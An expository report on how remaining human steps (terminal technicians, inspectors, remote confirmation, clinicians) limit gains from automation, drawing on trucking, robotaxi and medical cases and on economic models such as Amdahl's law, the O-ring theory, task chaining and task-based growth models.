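# Human Bottlenecks in Automation: How Unautomated Partners Limit What AI Can Do

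## How an automated role depends on the people around it

Human bottlenecks in automation are steps that people or institutions still perform and that limit the output of a process after machines have taken over other steps. Economists studied such limits long before modern AI, partly to explain why some countries produce so much more than others. The subject has since become practical. Robotaxis share streets with police officers and pedestrians, and software that sorts X-rays passes its results to hospitals with a fixed number of scanners. How fast AI changes the economy depends partly on how much these remaining steps hold back the rest.

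Aurora Innovation's self-driving trucks rely on people at its terminal in Palmer, Texas, south of Dallas. FreightWaves described the routine in *Landing and launching terminals for autonomous trucks getting closer*, when Aurora still kept a safety driver in the cab. A truck leaves the interstate, drives itself to a landing pad and stops. Its outside lights change colour once it has left autonomous mode, to show people they can approach. They swap the trailer, calibrate the sensors, do any maintenance, and inspect the newly joined tractor and trailer. The truck then goes to a launch pad, where a person approves the return to autonomous mode. Aurora put the whole stop at under an hour.

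Aurora has since begun driverless operations, and *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that its autonomous vehicles had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026. People are still needed for other work, such as unloading trailers, which the driving software does not do. On runs for the distributor McLane, Aurora's system drives between distribution centres, and McLane's own drivers take the goods on to customers (Quartz, 2026).

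In this report, a role is a set of tasks that one party performs within a longer chain of work, such as driving. A handoff is the point where work, goods or responsibility passes from one party to another. Several handoffs happen within an hour at the Palmer terminal, including the transfer of a trailer and the transfer of responsibility for the truck when somebody approves the relaunch. A human partner is a person or institution whose action an automated system needs, or must cope with, to produce its result. Examples include the technician who couples the trailer and the motorist who cuts in front of the truck on the interstate.

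A partner's step becomes a complementary bottleneck when it limits total output no matter how much the other steps improve. Many partners' steps never become one. If trucks reach the terminal far apart, the stop only delays each of them by an hour. But if thirty arrive together and there are crews for ten, the terminal limits how much freight the fleet can move, and better driving software doesn't help. Aurora planned to sequence arrivals during busy periods.

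### Four kinds of dependence

An automated system can depend on its partners in four ways. It may have to wait until they have capacity. It may share their errors. They may change their behaviour because the machine is there. And it may be unable to run unless they give permission or accept liability.

An automated system's dependence on people is easiest to see when it has to wait because they are too busy to respond. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks for a confirmation check before it proceeds. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers arrived late, and the waiting cars added to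 the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to a comment from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, some of them blocked other robotaxis, so clearing the jam could mean freeing particular cars first. The confirmation system had worked on ordinary days and in smaller outages, but it could not keep up when so many cars asked at once.

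In freight, a shortage of inspectors can limit self-driving trucks. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA, 2023), which sets inspection standards for trucks in North America, concluded that current roadside inspections do not suit trucks under automated control, because the officer needs a driver to press the brake pedal and work the lights. Under CVSA's replacement, a certified inspector must pass the tractor and trailer before the trip, and a pass lasts 24 hours. *Enhanced Inspections*, a report by the self-driving truck company Kodiak on its first year with the scheme, gives an average inspection time of 38 minutes, compared with 15 to 20 for a driver's ordinary pre-trip check. Kodiak noted that more inspectors would need training as the scheme grew.

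*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays in five British hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34.1, but the median wait for a CT scan, the next test, was 53 days with or without the software. The researchers suggest that the trusts lacked the capacity to report at once and to arrange the tests that follow. Limited capacity may not be the only cause, though, because an earlier study by some of the same team, under similar constraints, cut the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis from 63 days to 32. That study changed the handoff itself, with radiographers reading the X-ray immediately and sending patients straight to a same-day CT.

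A partner's faulty equipment can also stop an automated truck. Kodiak usually pulls its customers' trailers, and 95% of the defects its inspectors found in the first year were on trailers. Only 59% of the partners' trailers passed its inspection, although 70% passed a traditional driver's check. One failed component on the tractor or the trailer grounds the whole truck, so a flat tyre on the trailer stops it even if the tractor is well kept and its software is flawless. These figures come from Kodiak and make its own tractors look good, but a trailer defect would ground the truck whatever the exact percentages.

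Colonoscopy software that marks possible polyps on the video can mark only those on the part of the bowel wall that the doctor has brought into view. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, a single-centre study, doctors with low detection rates found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 20% of procedures with the software and 19.3% without. Doctors with high rates found them in 45.8% with it and 39.2% without. Each group had just two doctors and the second gap could be due to chance, so the study illustrates this dependence on the doctor more than it supports it. The San Francisco cars were affected by a power grid failure, and falling back on a four-way stop works only to the extent that other drivers take their turns.

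People who change their behaviour around a machine are harder to plan for, because its builder tested it with people who had not yet adapted to it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues. Across 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before detection software came into routine use and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have come to rely on the software, but the study was not randomised, so the patients may also have differed. A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with such software. It found no significant loss of skill afterwards, though a modest loss is within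 its margin of error.

People can also adapt in ways that help. Several of Kodiak's partners used its rejections to improve their own trailer maintenance, and by late 2025 Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars.

A machine that works can still be kept out of use because of permission or liability. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed. Manufacturers can also impose conditions. Quartz reported that a person still rode in Aurora's cab on the McLane runs, without operating the truck, because its manufacturer, Paccar, had asked for an observer. Having someone in the cab means the customer saves less than the technology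 allows. In England, NICE, which advises the health service on what to use, had recommended no AI product for reading chest X-rays as of the LungIMPACT paper, partly out of concern that false alarms would wear down the people who check them.

### A sum for speed and a sum for quality

Call the time a job takes 1. A machine makes a share s of the work k times faster, and people do the remaining 1 − s as they did before. The job now takes (1 − s) + s/k, so the whole is

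1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Suppose machines take over 90% of the time. If they are ten times faster than people, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster. If they are a hundred times faster, it goes 9.2 times faster. No value of k gets past 10, because the last tenth takes as long as it ever did.

The formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, although Amdahl (1967) contained no equation. He was arguing against computers built from many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions in real computing work went on managing data, which he called "housekeeping", and that share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping ran in sequence, so extra processors could not shorten it. A special-purpose design might halve it but was unlikely to cut it to a third, and Amdahl put the resulting ceiling at five to seven times the speed of a single sequential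 machine. Lecture notes such as *Moore's Law*, from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, now give the general limit as 1/(1 − P), where P is the share of the work that can run in parallel.

Applied to the X-ray trial, the sum makes the disappointing result look much less surprising. Reporting took 47 hours of a wait of 53 days, or just under 4%. Software that made reporting instantaneous would have shortened the typical wait by about that much and no more. (This is rough, since the two medians cover different groups of patients.)

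Amdahl's formula makes two assumptions that often fail outside a computer. The first is that the job stays the same size, but people tend to take on bigger jobs when machine work gets cheaper. An hour at the terminal adds half as much time per mile to a route that is twice as long. The second is that the human part takes as long as it did before. In practice, a faster machine sends more work to the same few people, and a queue forms, as it did at Waymo. Larger jobs can push the gain above what the formula predicts and queues can push it below, so the tenfold figure is a first estimate of the ceiling for a given job.

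Steps in a process can affect quality as well as speed, because one step can spoil the work of another. If a product needs ten steps to succeed, and nine succeed 99% of the time while one succeeds half the time, multiplying the rates shows that about 46% of products come out right. Perfecting the nine good steps would raise that to 50%, while improving the bad one to 99% would raise it to about 90%.

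*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) builds an economic theory on this multiplication. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold made its O-rings malfunction. Kremer defines a worker's quality q as the expected share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. With n tasks and one unit of capital, expected output is q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB, where B is output per worker when every task is done perfectly. In this model, quantity cannot substitute for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good chef.

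The value of raising any one q is proportional to the product of all the others, so the firms with the best workers in the other tasks will pay the most for a good worker in the last one. Kremer used this to explain why skilled people cluster in the same firms and why small differences in skill between countries could produce enormous differences in income. He was writing about human workers, but the same logic applies if very high-quality machines take over nine of the ten tasks. A careful person in the tenth task is then worth more than before, and a careless one costs the firm more. The model doesn't predict whether the firm will train that person or replace them.

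Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent of each other, and in the basic model nobody catches a mistake before it does damage. Real chains contain checks, and people do much of the checking. These checks reduce the loss of quality but cause delays. When a trailer failed Kodiak's inspection, the partner could fix it quickly about 90% of the time, so the defect caused a delay in the yard instead of a problem on the highway.

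### From one chain to a whole economy

Economists call an essential task a weak link when its low output limits total output. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents a theory of why countries differ in income, in which a problem at any point in a production chain can cut output substantially when the inputs complement one another. The size of the cut depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the elasticity is below one, every task is essential, and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. For example, suppose two equally important tasks have an elasticity of one half and each produces 1 unit, for a total output of 1. If a machine increases the first without limit while people keep the second at 1, total output approaches 2 but never exceeds it. With an elasticity of one or more,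 there is no such limit.

Human bottlenecks matter most for claims about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects weak links to slow any acceleration in economic growth, because computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. In his slides on the subject, he cautions that changes that take 30 years instead of 5 can be just as large.

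Dependence on human partners raises the questions of how much and for how long they will slow transformative AI, and whether this dependence creates pressure to remove them altogether. Amdahl's law shows where such pressure would come from. The maximum speedup is 10 times when machines do 90% of the work, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%, so removing each further slice of human work is worth more than removing the last. The final slices often include the checks, such as those done by the person at the launch pad or whoever answers a robotaxi's request for confirmation. After the San Francisco backlog, Waymo began refining its confirmation procedure and updating its cars to cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports supervised tests of weigh stations and truck-stop fuelling, along with plans for new trucks that would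 run without the observer. Both steps may be safe, but in each case the company responded to a human partner by trying to depend less on that partner.

Formal models can show how low the ceiling is under given assumptions, and when automating several steps together is worthwhile even though automating any one of them alone is not. They cannot show whether the real elasticity is 0.5 or 1.5. Controlled experiments with drivers and clinicians can establish whether people act differently beside a machine, but they usually have few participants and last a short time. Records from working trucks, cars and hospitals are the most direct evidence about pressure, because they better show which step caused a delay and what the operator did next. However, companies write many of those records themselves, and an incident like the power cut has no comparison group. Measurements of finished output in software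 and research are the most direct evidence about slower progress, because they compare a faster task with what is eventually delivered. They seldom identify which partner is responsible when the gain shrinks along the way.

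## Models of a single workflow

Amdahl's formula and Kremer's multiplication both assume a fixed division of work between machines and people. In practice a firm chooses that division, and two models from 2026 derive its choice when the steps affect one another. Gans and Goldfarb's model tracks the working time that a machine frees, while Demirer and colleagues' model counts how often a person has to stop and check. Both can produce bundled adoption, where automating several steps together pays even though automating any one alone does not.

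### Where the freed time goes

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, put Kremer's multiplication inside a single job. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks. The quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity, and the job's output is the product of all the qualities. The tasks are alike, so the worker does best by giving each the same time, and output is (ah/n)ⁿ. At a cost of r per task, the firm can rent a machine that does the task at a fixed quality θ. The worker then spends no time on that task and has more for the others. If machines do k of the tasks, output is

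θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an article that restates the model for general readers, calls this the focus effect. Output rises if the machine is at least as good at the task as the worker was. It can also rise if the machine is worse, because the worker now does the remaining tasks better. Comparing the two expressions shows that output rises when θ exceeds the worker's old quality, ah/n, multiplied by ((n − k)/n) to the power (n − k)/k. When one task out of three is automated, that multiplier is 0.44, so a machine 45% as good as the worker would still raise output.

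A machine that raises output is still not worth using if it costs more than the extra output is worth. In an invented job with three tasks, the quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it. A machine has quality 0.6 and costs 0.15 units of output.

| Tasks automated | Worker's time on each remaining task | Output | Cost of machines | Output minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 of the day | 0.037 | 0 | 0.037 |
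| One | 1/2 of the day | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Two | The whole day | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Three | None | 0.216 | 0.45 | −0.234 |

One machine adds 0.113 to output but costs 0.15, so it loses money. Two machines add 0.323 and cost 0.30, so together they are profitable. The second machine adds 0.21, nearly twice as much as the first, because it multiplies output that the first has already raised. The last task stays with the worker because a third machine would do it at 0.6, while the worker, with a whole day for it, does it at 1.

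As machine quality improves gradually from zero, the firm in this example buys nothing until quality reaches 0.58, then buys two machines at once. One machine is never the best choice. This result depends on the price. At 0.05 per machine, the firm does best with one when quality is between about 0.35 and 0.38. Gans and Goldfarb therefore conclude only that automation *can* require bundled adoption.

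A firm that evaluated the machines one at a time would lose money on its trial of a single machine, and its managers might cancel a project that would have been profitable at twice the size. Gans and Goldfarb make a related criticism of exposure indices, which score a job by adding up the tasks AI could do. They argue that these indices overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks complement one another.

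### What the remaining worker is worth

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans interprets this as a possible example of the focus effect, since the tasks left to people may be the ones that determine the quality of the service. In the three-task job, an extra 1% of the worker's time adds about three times as much output with two machines as with none. This is why labour income can rise under partial automation.

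The worker may not get the gain. When machines cost 0.15 each, the firm has 0.06 left after paying for two, so it can pay the worker at most 0.06, compared with 0.037 with no machines. This ceiling rises as machines get cheaper, reaching 0.216 when a machine costs 0.072. Below that price, the firm could also profit from using three machines and no worker, so the ceiling starts to fall. It is 0.144 if the machines are free, and 0.045 if they are free and their quality is 0.95. Gans says more generally that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker contributes more while the firm's outside option improves.

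Higher pay for each worker also doesn't determine how many workers a firm employs. In an example from *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten and demand stays the same, the firm keeps one worker. If lower prices attract enough new buyers, the firm hires more workers.

The same article argues that firms have most reason to automate jobs that contain few tasks. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one task, it saves the worker's whole wage if that was the last task left, but must keep paying the worker if 19 others still need a person. A reader commented under the article that a job with many tasks could then become steadily more valuable until one task remained, and vanish soon afterwards.

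The article's main concern is long-haul trucking, where the driver mostly drives and other people load and unload. Aurora's terminal at Palmer suggests a narrower conclusion, because a firm can save the driver's wage and still depend on technicians and inspectors.

### One check for several steps

The order of tasks makes no difference in that model. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, instead put the steps in a sequence, and the firm must complete all of them to produce anything. A worker can do a step by hand, or prompt an AI to do it, check the result and try again until it is right. If each round takes t minutes and the AI succeeds with probability q, the step takes t/q minutes on average.

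An AI chain is a run of consecutive steps done by AI, with a human checking only the last one. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who lets AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and reads only the report. The chain's expected time is the time for one round at the last step, divided by the product of all the steps' success rates. Each added step makes the whole attempt more likely to fail but doesn't add a check.

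The paper works through a case with three steps (the minutes are only a convenient unit):

| Step | By hand | One AI round, with check | AI success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If the firm assigned each step separately, it would give steps 1 and 2 to the worker and step 3 to AI, and the work would take 35.4 minutes. Chaining all three steps would take 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes.

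AI does step 2, even though the worker could do it in about half the time, because it lies between two steps that are worth joining. Chaining step 2 to step 3 alone would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes if they were kept separate. But once step 2 is in the chain, adding step 1 takes another 0.8 minutes and saves 25.

Demirer and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the person's advantage at a step, given suitable neighbouring steps. They also prove that, within such a group of steps, improving the AI never causes a step to return to a person. So a person can lose a step to AI even if the AI has not improved at that step. If the success rate at step 1 were 0.3, the three-step chain would take 49 minutes and a person would still do step 2. Raising that rate to 0.95 is enough to shift step 2 to AI.

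### Why the order matters and gains come in jumps

Another of their examples has four steps. Two are hard for AI and take 6 minutes each by hand or 11.7 with AI. The other two are easier for AI and take 8 minutes each by hand or 8.6 with AI. Each step is quicker by hand, and doing all four by hand takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are adjacent, AI can do both with one check in 12.2 minutes instead of 16, which cuts the total to about 24.2. If hard and easy steps alternate, any chain of steps done by AI includes a hard one and is slower than working by hand, so the firm uses no AI.

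To measure this, the paper defines a fragmentation index. The index is the expected cost of the workflow under a planner who can foresee which steps AI would get right on the first try, chains each unbroken run of them where that saves time, and does every other step separately in the cheaper way. When every check takes the same time, the index is between 0.125 and 1.25 times the lowest achievable cost. These bounds are loose, but the index is much easier to calculate than the best arrangement, and it falls when the steps AI does reliably are next to each other.

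The same arithmetic produces the jumps. Let α be the general quality of AI, and take a two-step job in which AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹. When α is below 0.5, the worker does everything, which takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step, and the total time falls gradually to 10.3 minutes. Above that, the firm chains both steps, and the total falls to 4 minutes as α approaches 1. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.92 saves 3.7 minutes, while raising it from 0.92 to 1 saves 6.3. At the point where chaining becomes faster, the time saved by a small increase in α rises nearly thirtyfold.

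A workflow's modest gains so far are therefore a poor guide to its next ones, and so to how long human steps will slow AI down. Demirer and colleagues compare the pattern with steam, electricity and computers, which brought small gains until firms reorganised around them. However, their model predicts jumps within a single workflow. Thousands of firms with different thresholds would presumably reorganise at different times, so their combined gains would look smoother.

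### Evidence from occupations and business processes

To test the model, the team needed to know whether AI could do each step, whether people already used AI for it, and where it came in the sequence. They started with O\*NET, a US government database that lists roughly 18,000 tasks for more than 850 occupations. Human raters had already labelled which tasks would take at most half as long with a language model. Data on actual use came from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks.

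O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so the researchers gave each occupation's task list to GPT-5-mini, a language model, and asked for the most reasonable order. They then tried ten other prompts and checked the method against processes whose order they knew. They also used a second dataset, the American Productivity & Quality Center's Process Classification Framework, in which working groups of practitioners listed 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, in the order people do them. This dataset has no information about AI, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the O\*NET task closest to it in meaning.

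In both datasets, steps done with AI came in longer runs than they did when the steps were randomly reshuffled. The average run was 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. In the occupational data, a step was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the step just before or after it did, after controlling for occupation group or type of activity. Whether steps two places away involved AI made no detectable difference.

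The evidence on fragmentation was mixed. Among business processes with the same share of steps that AI could do, those where such steps were more scattered used less AI. One standard deviation more fragmentation was associated with roughly a third of a standard deviation less use. In the occupational data, the estimate had the same sign but was close to zero and not statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to how the order of tasks was determined. Practitioners recorded it for the business processes, while a language model supplied it for the occupations.

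These patterns fit the model but don't show that chaining caused them, as the researchers acknowledge. The Claude data don't match the model's distinction between checked and unchecked steps, so the researchers counted both as AI use. Even if every run were a true chain, an average length of 1.45 would leave fewer than a third of the AI steps unchecked. Adjacent tasks may also be similar in ways the labels don't capture. In the business data, neighbouring steps with similar descriptions could get the same label, which would create runs even without chaining. The fragmentation result there is harder to explain away, although only 4% of the steps are labelled as using AI.

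### What the last few points of accuracy cost

Both models take the quality of the machine as given. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) lets the firm buy accuracy, and reaches a more cautious conclusion about full automation. More data, more computing and larger models make AI more accurate, but each further point of accuracy costs more than the last. Eventually the next point costs more than the labour it saves, and the firm does better to leave the remaining cases to a person.

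In a hypothetical example, a task costs 100 in wages if people do all of it, and an AI system that leaves a share x of the work to people costs 1/x. The total cost, 100x + 1/x, is lowest when x is 10%, at 20. If a hundred firms split the cost of the system equally, the best x for each firm falls to 1% and its total cost to 2. The lowest-cost option always leaves some work to people, but that share shrinks as more firms split the cost.

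Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, using 420 tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts that covered how accurate the work has to be. They found that a firm developing its own system would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision-related tasks, mostly through partial automation. When one provider serves the whole economy, that share rises sharply, and firms usually adopt systems that do the large majority of the task.

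Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their result for shared systems weakens this conclusion somewhat, because a person left with a very small part of the job is a different kind of partner from one who does half of it. Amdahl's formula also weakens it, because it makes the last parts of human work the most valuable to remove. Li and colleagues cost each task separately, so they do not count the check or handoff that a firm saves by also automating a neighbouring step. In the three-step chain, such savings made it worthwhile to use AI that succeeded 30% of the time. Demirer and colleagues, however, assume that the firm pays nothing to improve the AI, so their model leaves out the rising cost of accuracy.

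### Handoffs and modular work

A firm can also reorganize jobs around the machine. In the long-run version of the chain model, a job costs its total skill multiplied by its total time, since the firm pays for all of a worker's skills even while the worker uses only one. Splitting the work into narrow jobs avoids that waste but adds handoffs. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, three tasks need skills of 3, 1 and 2 and times of 1, 2 and 2. Handing over the work takes 3 units of time after the first task and 0.5 after the second. Three separate workers would cost 9 without handoffs, but they cost 18.5 with them. Giving the first two tasks to one person lowers the cost to 18.

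Suppose AI now does the first task and leaves a check that requires a skill of 1 and takes the same time as before. Three separate workers cost 10.5 and the combined job costs 11, so the firm splits the job. AI can therefore add a handoff between people as well as remove one. The paper makes no general prediction about whether jobs will get broader or narrower.

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans argues more specifically that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, and tends to widen it when running the machine takes knowledge that only the worker has. The landing pad at Palmer is close to a standardised interface, because a technician there doesn't need to know how the journey went.

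*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models how the case for adopting AI depends on whether an organisation is modular, meaning that its parts work independently. Better predictions lead one part to vary its decisions more, which causes trouble for other parts whose decisions have to match. Modularity limits this trouble, so a firm can adopt AI in one part without rebuilding the rest, but the firm gives up the gains from coordination. Where the parts can coordinate, changing the whole system at once may bring larger gains. That is bundled adoption on the scale of an organisation, and it would make human partners easier to keep in modular workplaces.

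Firms can also bypass a weak step. In a podcast episode, *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin give O-ring logic a weight of about 80% for an individual worker and 20% to 30% for an economy. These are guesses made in conversation, but the reasoning behind them is sound. The United States once relied on the shuttle to reach orbit, whereas there are now several ways to get there, each with its own weak links.

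### The assumptions that drive the results

Bundled adoption in the three-task job depends on the worker moving the freed time to the remaining tasks. If the worker still spends a third of the day on each remaining task, output is 0.067 with one machine and 0.12 with two, and neither purchase covers its cost. Employers often have other uses for spare hours. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, notes that an organisation may take on more projects or assign the freed capacity elsewhere.

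The chain model assumes that failures are independent, so it can overestimate or underestimate how long a chain takes. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed 73% of the time if their failures are unrelated, and 90% of the time if they fail on the same cases. Chains therefore take less time than the model predicts when failures coincide within one attempt. They take more time when the same jobs fail on every attempt, because trying again doesn't help. The 15.6-minute chain succeeds about one time in four, so the worker checks it nearly four times on average. If the same three quarters of jobs failed every time, and the worker gave up after one check and returned to the 35.4-minute arrangement, the average would be 30.4 minutes, and the saving would shrink from 20 minutes to 5.

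Retries must also be easy, which is true of a data analysis but not of a lane change. *The Last Human Gate* adds that a success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases cost more than average. Checks must be reliable and quick. In the chain model, the worker always recognises a bad result, and checking three steps takes no longer than checking one. The researchers note that a little extra checking time per step would not undermine their argument. In the three-step example, the final check takes 4 minutes, and the chain loses its advantage over the separate arrangement if that check takes more than about 9 minutes.

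Finally, people in both models respond to the machine only by reallocating their time. *Workflows and Automation* relaxes this assumption by supposing that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group then adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. Skill loss can also reverse the result of the three-task job, where the last task stays human because the worker does it at quality 1. If lack of practice on the other two tasks lowered that quality below 0.6, a third machine would raise output, and the firm would buy it at a low enough price.

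## Models of the whole economy

A firm can often bypass a weak step, but a whole economy has fewer ways to do so. If no electrician can rewire an old house any faster, switching electricians doesn't help. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of the American economy around the elasticity of substitution. They use it to measure how much automation has contributed to growth since 1950, then to project what AI might add. They warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change, and some already have.

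### Tasks that cannot stand in for one another

In the model, output Y comes from a large number of tasks:

Y = Z × [sum over all tasks of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines do, αᵢ is its importance, σ is the elasticity, and Z covers everything else that raises productivity. When σ is below one, the inner exponent is negative. A task that machines do in unlimited quantity then adds zero to the sum, while the other tasks add as much as before. Output therefore stays finite until machines do every task in unlimited quantity.

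In the model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task. Each has its own productivity at each task, and a firm switches to machines as soon as they do the task more cheaply. Different tasks, however, are very poor substitutes for one another.

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity between fixed tasks, at 0.3. Estimates of a related number, the elasticity between capital and labour, average 0.3 in one survey and range from 0.4 to 0.7 in newer papers. Those estimates include firms' freedom to automate in response to prices, so σ should be lower. Computers provide further evidence of a low elasticity. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to the owners of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms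 would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

### What automation contributed after 1950

In the paper's model, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. Suppose a task costs 10 either way today, and machines improve by 4% a year and people by 0.5%. In twenty years, the task would cost 4.6 with a machine and 9.1 with a person.

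Economists call the part of growth that extra hours and extra equipment do not explain total factor productivity. In the model its growth rate is

(other improvements + improvement in people) + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

Between 1950 and 2023, total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.2% a year, and capital's share of income averaged 35%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each was doing. Multiplying that gap by capital's share gives about 1.3 percentage points a year, so the gap accounts for roughly all of the growth in total factor productivity.

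They then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950, when machines did about a third of the tasks. In this scenario, machines keep improving at those tasks but take on no new ones. Their work becomes so cheap that capital's share of income falls to almost zero by 2023, against an actual 42%. The 3.6-point advantage then applies to a share near zero, and growth loses about 1.0 of its 1.2 points a year, or 87% using unrounded figures. Stopping automation in 1987 would have cut later productivity growth by 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in both retail and software, and 20% in computers.

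By this account, past growth came much more from automating additional tasks than from improving machines at tasks they already did. The exercise assumes that machines would have improved just as fast without revenue from new uses to fund the improvement. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that this need not hold, and call the result an accounting tool.

### How ChatGPT counted the automated tasks

No statistical agency records what share of an economy's tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches the web and writes reports. For each sector, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. The average estimate for private business rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.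 Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

Jones and Tonetti call ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate a "heroic measurement", and their whole result depends on it. They find the first bracket in the growth equation by subtraction. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Automation explains 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points, which leaves −0.1. If ChatGPT's estimate were twice the true rate, automation would explain only 1.2 points and leave 1.1, and the measured advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti leave the 87% figure blank for that case.

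The result also depends on the elasticity, though less strongly. At an elasticity of 0.1, freezing automation removes 57% of growth. At 0.5 it removes 134%, so productivity would have fallen without further automation.

In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti described the ChatGPT estimate as the key "weak link" in their results and promised to improve on it. Their slides from the same month list Google's Gemini as a check. That helps less than a human panel would, since two language models trained on much the same text may share mistakes. The printed instructions for the car industry still refer to "the fraction of farms" that have automated a task. The restriction to tasks that existed in 1950 may matter more than these problems. If many of the jobs created since then are hard to automate, the human share has shrunk more slowly than ChatGPT's figures suggest.

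### Seventeen limitless tasks out of twenty

Jones says in his slides that making 17 out of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. The size of the effect depends on what happens to the people who worked on those 17.

Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks, with one worker producing one unit of each. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula reduces to 20 divided by the sum of 1/Yᵢ, so output starts at 20/20, or 1. If machines make the output of 17 tasks unlimited, the terms for those tasks fall to zero. Total output rises to 20/3, or 6.7, if the 17 displaced workers do nothing else. If they instead spread evenly over the other three tasks and do them as well as the workers already there, each of those three tasks has 6.7 workers and total output rises to 44.4.

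| Elasticity | Output if workers stay put | Output if all move to the last three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 10.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 44.4 |

The elasticity determines how large both numbers are, but moving workers multiplies output by 6.7 in every row, because the last three tasks always get 6.7 times as many workers. At the elasticities that Jones and Tonetti think realistic, most of the gain comes from people changing jobs.

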